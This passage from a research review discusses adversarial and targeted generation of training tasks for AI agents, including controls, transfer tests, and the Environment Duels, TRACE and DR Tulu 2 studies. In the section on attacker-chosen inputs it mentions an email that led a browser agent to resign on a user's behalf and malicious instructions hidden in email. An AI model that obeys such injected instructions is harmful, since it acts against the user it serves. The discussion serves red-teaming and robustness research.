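| 15% blocked | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% blocked | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The larger model gained 4.4 points from the stronger setting, while the smaller model's score fell. Blocking also lowered the average by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter generator wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

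Some of the extra variety came from badly posed questions. A checking model judged 79% of the usable questions that the larger model wrote under blocking to be well posed, compared with 91% of those it wrote without blocking. But blocking also put far more questions in the target range of difficulty, and the number with correct answers doubled from 163 to 325. To separate the effect of variety from that of wrong answers, the researchers kept only questions whose answers another model confirmed, then trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on questions written under blocking averaged 41.3%, and the other averaged 38.2%. Having more confirmed questions may account for part of that difference.

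A population of generators could also add variety, since each one can specialise in a different weakness. The results so far are modest. Populations delayed new attackers in Czempin and Gleave's laser-tag game but did not help minimax training in the mazes of Dennis and colleagues. If the same failure brings every generator its highest reward, they can all converge on it, unless the reward also depends on what the others have found.

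### Improbable inputs that an attacker would choose

Limits based on probability suit unplanned dangers, such as ice. But an attacker looks for inputs that are rare in ordinary use, because training has missed them. A generator restricted to probable tasks would be unlikely to find the ring attack on KataGo or the email that made a browser agent resign on the user's behalf.

For these cases, the limit should depend on what an attacker can do. An opponent in Go can play any legal move, however strange. Someone emailing a browser agent can write any text but can't change the user's request, and OpenAI's training scenarios for GPT-Red define the attacker's control this way. A reckless driver can cut in or brake hard but can't exceed the grip of the tyres, and no driver can make a lorry reverse at 90 kilometres an hour, so the limit rules out the lorry example. STRIVE roughly follows this rule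 by exempting the attacking vehicle from the probability penalty but not from the physics.

Correcting for true frequencies, as SAMPLR does, also stops making sense when an attacker chooses the input. If one email in 100,000 contains a malicious instruction today, a policy tuned to that frequency might reasonably do little to guard against such instructions. But once an attack works, its author can send it to everyone. The frequency then depends on how vulnerable the policy is, so training has no fixed rate to match.

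Developers still have to judge what an attacker can do. If they underestimate the attacker, the search will miss real weaknesses. If they overestimate the attacker, the policy will practise against attacks that nobody could carry out and may get worse at ordinary work, as the driving planner did when it had only one group of settings for both danger and everyday traffic.

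## Measuring transfer to tasks the generator did not make

A policy that trains on a generator's tasks and then does well on new ones from the same generator may have learned only patterns specific to that generator. Evidence of transfer has to come from tasks made some other way, and some sources of test tasks are more informative than others.

| Test tasks | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
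|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same generator | the policy did not just memorise its training tasks | whether it learned anything beyond that generator's habits |
| Hand-made tasks | it copes with situations that a person thought important | how it does elsewhere, since there are usually only a few |
| Tasks from another generator | its success does not depend on one generator's habits | whether the two generators share habits |
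| Established benchmarks | it improved on tasks that other people chose | whether those tasks are sound and resemble the target tasks |
| Real use | it works where developers need it | which part of the training was responsible |

Shared habits are a concern with language models. In *Environment Duels*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 90 text games. Eight of the nine used rules that depend on whether a count is odd or even, without being asked to. Two models separately wrote a game about finding the fault in a cooling system with unreliable instruments. A policy trained on one of these games and tested on the other would already have seen a similar puzzle.

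A narrower test starts from a single failure. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds "sibling tasks", which keep the suspected cause of a failure and change the rest of the task. If an agent analyses a spreadsheet and stops without saving its report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer. If the same mistake turns up in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three, the system treats it as a recurring fault in the agent. If it turns up in none, the system treats it as specific to the first task. The system is for diagnosis, but siblings kept out of training would also make a good transfer test, because they would show whether a policy had learned to save its work or had only learned one spreadsheet task.

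Tests close to real use are rarer. The Allen Institute for AI trained robots entirely in simulation and tested them on unfamiliar physical objects. Its simulations were varied rather than adversarial, so the result is better evidence for varying simulations than for searching for failures.

### When the failure rate falls

The failure rate on generated tasks is easy to track during training, but the tasks change along with the policy. Suppose the rate falls from 60% to 30%. A developer who has saved early and late copies of both the policy and the generator can test each policy on tasks from each generator. The invented failure rates below illustrate three possible explanations for the drop.

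| What happened | Early policy, early tasks | Late policy, late tasks | Early policy, late tasks | Late policy, early tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator weakened | 60% | 30% | 32% | 58% |
| The generator narrowed | 60% | 30% | 85% | 58% |
| The policy improved | 60% | 30% | 62% | 31% |

The first two columns are the same in every row, and a training log contains only those two. If the generator weakened, the early policy would have done almost as well on the late tasks. If the generator narrowed its range of tasks, the late policy has learned one kind of task well but has barely improved on the rest. Only the last row shows general improvement, and only on one generator's tasks.

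The opposite mistake is also possible, because a generator that targets a fixed solve rate can keep the failure rate level while the policy gets much better.

### Controls

A sound comparison gives each method the same total compute, including the compute used to search for tasks. Counting only policy updates leaves out that search. If a method uses 10,000 attempts to choose its tasks and another 10,000 to train on them, the method it is compared with should get 20,000 training attempts.

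The comparison also needs a baseline trained on randomly generated tasks, preferably from the same generator and through the same validity gate. Without it, a gain over the untrained policy shows only that training on more tasks helps. The Lean experiments of Bailey and colleagues came close to this baseline with a frozen Conjecturer, which wrote theorems but did not learn from the policy's results.

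Each method needs several training runs because chance differences between runs can be as large as the effects under study. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, two equally good methods with one run each will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. With five runs each, their average scores will differ by that much about one time in 30.

Finally, researchers should choose the test tasks before training and report the results on all of them. If a method has no effect and is tested on ten independent benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears to show a gain is about 40%. For hardening, these tests should measure not only average performance but also performance on the policy's worst tasks, as *No Regrets* does, and against a new attacker trained against the finished policy.

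### Environment Duels

In an October 2026 experiment by Jin and colleagues, nine models each wrote ten games, two in each of five areas such as planning and causal diagnosis, and a hint for each game. The aim was a game that capable players fail without the hint and pass with it. The instructions required every rule to be stated or discoverable before an irreversible choice, and the hint was supposed to explain a strategy without revealing the answer.

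All nine models then played every game, including their own, from four starting situations, with and without the hint. A player had 24 actions and saw only the game's text. Every model also revised its games once, and all nine played the revised versions, for a total of

$$90 \times 9 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 12{,}960$$

episodes. The benefit of a hint, which Jin and colleagues call hint lift, is

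$$p^{h} - p^{0},$$

where $p^{h}$ is the solve rate with the hint and $p^{0}$ the solve rate without it. It equals the share of attempts that the hint rescues minus the share that it spoils.

This measure excludes some of the tasks that a reward for failure would favour. No hint can help a policy reach the walled-off goal in maze C, so C has a hint lift of zero. In maze E, a useful hint could raise the solve rate well above zero. But a hint that named the correct door would make maze D look like an excellent task, which is why hints must not reveal hidden facts.

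The audit found a case in which that ban had failed. Jin and colleagues examined the only three of the 360 starting situations that all nine models had failed in at least one of the two conditions. No model had solved any of the three without the hint, but with it eight models solved one and four solved each of the other two. Two of the strongest models read the code and found a winning sequence of moves for all three, yet judged them invalid, and a manual review reached the same conclusion. One came from a game in which the player had to plan deliveries but couldn't see the deadlines until after delivering. The other two came from a single game whose stated rule for temperature changes didn't match its code.

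The delivery game was a nearly perfect result for its author, with no successes in nine attempts without the hint and eight in nine with it. A large hint lift can therefore indicate missing information. The researchers excluded these three cases from their results but kept the other starting situations from the same games, which presumably had the same flaws. The audit would also have missed any unfair game that one model happened to win by guessing.

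Before revising a game, its author saw anonymous statistics on how the other models had done, along with three pairs of attempts. Each pair showed the same player with and without the hint. The author could change the game or the hint but not the basic task.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate without the hint | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Solve rate with the hint | 91.2% | 91.9% |
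| Hint lift | 6.3 points | 13.4 points |
| Failures that the hint fixes | 69.6% | 79.0% |

The revised games were harder only for players without the hint, which suggests that the models that revised them had added the intended kind of difficulty and not just broken more games. Players still won nearly four in five attempts without the hint. The same nine models played the revised games from the same starting situations, so the figures don't show how a new player would do. The amount of revision also varied by model. GPT-5.6-Sol left its games essentially unchanged, while Gemini-3.8-Flash mostly rewrote its hints.

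### Hint lift and gains from training

Jin and colleagues then tested whether hint lift predicts which games are worth training on. They had four of the models, including Qwen3.8-27B, write 200 games each, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.8-27B on each set. The training was brief and used no hints, with four attempts at each game, or 800 per copy. They then measured each copy on five established benchmarks of mathematics, tool use, programming and general reasoning. The table gives the gains in points, along with the hint lift that Qwen3.8-27B had shown on each model's games in the earlier duel.

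| Author of the games | Hint lift in the duel | Mean gain | AIME | ACEBench-Agent | EvalPlus | LiveBench | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 17.5 | +2.0 | +4.2 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B itself | 10.0 | +1.3 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Inkling-Small | 10.0 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +0.6 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 | +0.1 | +1.4 | −1.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
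| (score before training) | | | 73.1 | 64.1 | 83.6 | 63.1 | 20.6 |

The mean gains fall in the same order as the hint lifts. This is a test of transfer, since the benchmarks were not built from the games, and all four sets were the same size. However, there are only four data points, and the orders would match one time in 12 even if the gains were unrelated to hint lift.

The hint lifts are rough estimates. Each comes from about 40 pairs of attempts, so a lift of 17.5 points means the hint helped in seven more pairs than it hurt, 10 points means four more, and 5 points means two more. The standard error of each figure is at least 3 to 6 points. The gains have no error bars either, and some are small in absolute terms. AIME, a mathematics competition, contributes 60 problems over the two years tested, so the largest gain in the table amounts to two or three more problems solved. In *CompassPlay*,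 the mathematics scores of repeated runs varied by one to three points.

The prediction also depends on using the learner's own hint lift. When hint lift was averaged over all nine players, GPT-5.6-Sol ranked seventh or lower, yet its games taught Qwen3.8-27B the most. One possible reason is that a hint a weaker model can't follow may still point to something a stronger one is ready to learn. The result also means that a developer can't rank generators once and use the ranking for every policy.

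DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the hardest games in the duel, but its games gave almost no benefit. Difficulty was a poor predictor of benefit, consistent with the earlier results on rewards for failure. Hint lift may have predicted the gains partly because a game that Qwen3.8-27B always wins leaves no room for a hint to help and also gives no training signal. The learner's $p(1-p)$ on each set of games might therefore have predicted the gains just as well, but Jin and colleagues don't report that comparison.

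Hint lift is also expensive to measure. The duel cost roughly $5,400, and about 85% of that went on playing the games rather than writing them.

### TRACE

The models in Environment Duels were adversarial generators because they were instructed to write games that others would fail. A generator can also use a policy's failures without trying to cause new ones. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, April 2026) describes such a system, which is targeted rather than adversarial because it looks for skills that an agent lacks and builds practice for them.

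1. The agent attempts tasks in the target environment, such as a simulated customer-service desk.
2. A language model compares the successful and failed attempts and lists the skills that the tasks need. It then labels each skill in each attempt as present, lacking or not needed.
3. The system keeps a skill if it was lacking in at least 10% of all failures and if its error rate was at least 20 percentage points higher in failures than in successes.
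4. For each remaining skill, a language model writes a practice environment with the same tools and formats as the target. A program checks success, for example by comparing the final database with the correct one.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a separate adapter for each skill, which is a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged model. When a new task arrives, the model picks one adapter or none.

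The comparison in the third step provides some protection against degenerate tasks. If an ambiguous instruction makes the agent appear to lack a skill equally often in successes and failures, the gap is near zero and the system ignores that skill. In ten repetitions on customer-service tasks, the analysis identified the same three skills every time and a fourth eight times, so the diagnosis was at least consistent.

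Kang and colleagues tested the system on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. They gave each training method the same number of steps and the prompt-writing method an equal number of attempts.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning directly on the target environment | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning in general-purpose synthetic environments | 38.4% |
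| Automatic rewriting of the prompt, using the same list of skills | 39.6% |
| TRACE's environments, one shared adapter | 40.9% |
| TRACE's environments, a separate adapter for each skill | 47.0% |

The full TRACE system, which keeps each skill in a separate adapter, solved 77 of 164 tasks, compared with 63 for a policy trained on general-purpose environments. With one shared adapter, the policy trained on TRACE's environments solved 67. So roughly ten of the 14 extra tasks came from using separate adapters, and four came from the choice of practice tasks. A difference of four tasks is well within chance. On a second benchmark, the number of perfectly completed tasks rose from 19 to 26 out of 129, while direct training reached 22.

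The diagnosis used the agent's attempts in the same benchmark environment that later produced the scores. Direct training had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the results don't show that the agent improved anywhere else. Improvement in that one environment may be enough for a developer who cares about one customer-service desk.

### DR Tulu 2

Research agents, which answer a question by searching the web many times, allow a test closer to real use. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) compared agents trained with live web search to agents trained in a simulation, and tested both on the live web.

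According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 1, 2026), a single attempt at a research task often takes more than 100 searches, so training on the live web is slow and expensive. The simulation starts from a collection of documents and a few seeds, such as names or facts. An agent explores the documents and writes questions and a way to grade the answers. The system then predicts what an agent is likely to search for and downloads the relevant pages once, so all later searches use a local copy. The simulation is meant to provide affordable practice in a chosen subject, such as finance or science. Like TRACE, it is targeted and not adversarial.

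| | Accuracy on the live web | Search fees in training | Average wait for searches per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5% | (none) | (none) |
| Trained with live search | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
| Trained in simulation | 38.2% | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

The researchers conclude that they observed no gap between simulation and reality, which is a safer reading of these numbers than that simulation is better. Earlier studies had found that agents trained on local copies did worse on the live web. The choice of pages may explain part of the difference. With the same questions, training on pages selected by this system gave better results than training on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

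The researchers also found that training with a weaker search engine led to more persistent searching and higher accuracy on the live web. A poor search engine is a mild, unplanned adversary, because it makes every question harder without making the answer key wrong. It also resembles the changes EnvHarness makes to an agent's environment, but here the harder training did carry over to the live web.

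In a broader comparison, the finished agent averaged 49.3% on ten benchmarks, against 39.6% for the best earlier open research agent. This gap is weak evidence of the generated tasks' effect, because the new agent also trained with higher limits. It could use up to 150 tool calls and 128,000 tokens per attempt, while earlier open agents had 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and sometimes as few as 10 calls.

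### Better tasks or more practice

None of these three studies isolates the value of searching for tasks that a policy fails. Jin and colleagues kept the number of games equal, so quantity can't explain why one author's games improved the model more than another's. But the games also differed in subject, difficulty and probably the number of flaws. The study had no comparison set of random or hand-made games, so any 200 playable games might have produced much of the gain over the untrained model. TRACE changed both the practice tasks and the separate adapters. The main comparison in DR Tulu 2 concerns where the agent searches, not how its questions were chosen.

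Three training sets from the same generator, all passing the same validity gate, would separate these causes better.

1. A fixed number of tasks, drawn without any search for failures.
2. The same number of tasks, selected by the search.
3. A larger number of unsearched tasks, with enough extra training on them to use up the computing time that the search took.

If the second set beats the first but not the third, the search works, but spending the same money on more ordinary practice would have worked at least as well. If it beats both, the choice of tasks matters apart from the amount spent. Checking a random sample from each set by hand would then show whether the searched tasks were better because they exposed real weaknesses or only because fewer of them were broken.
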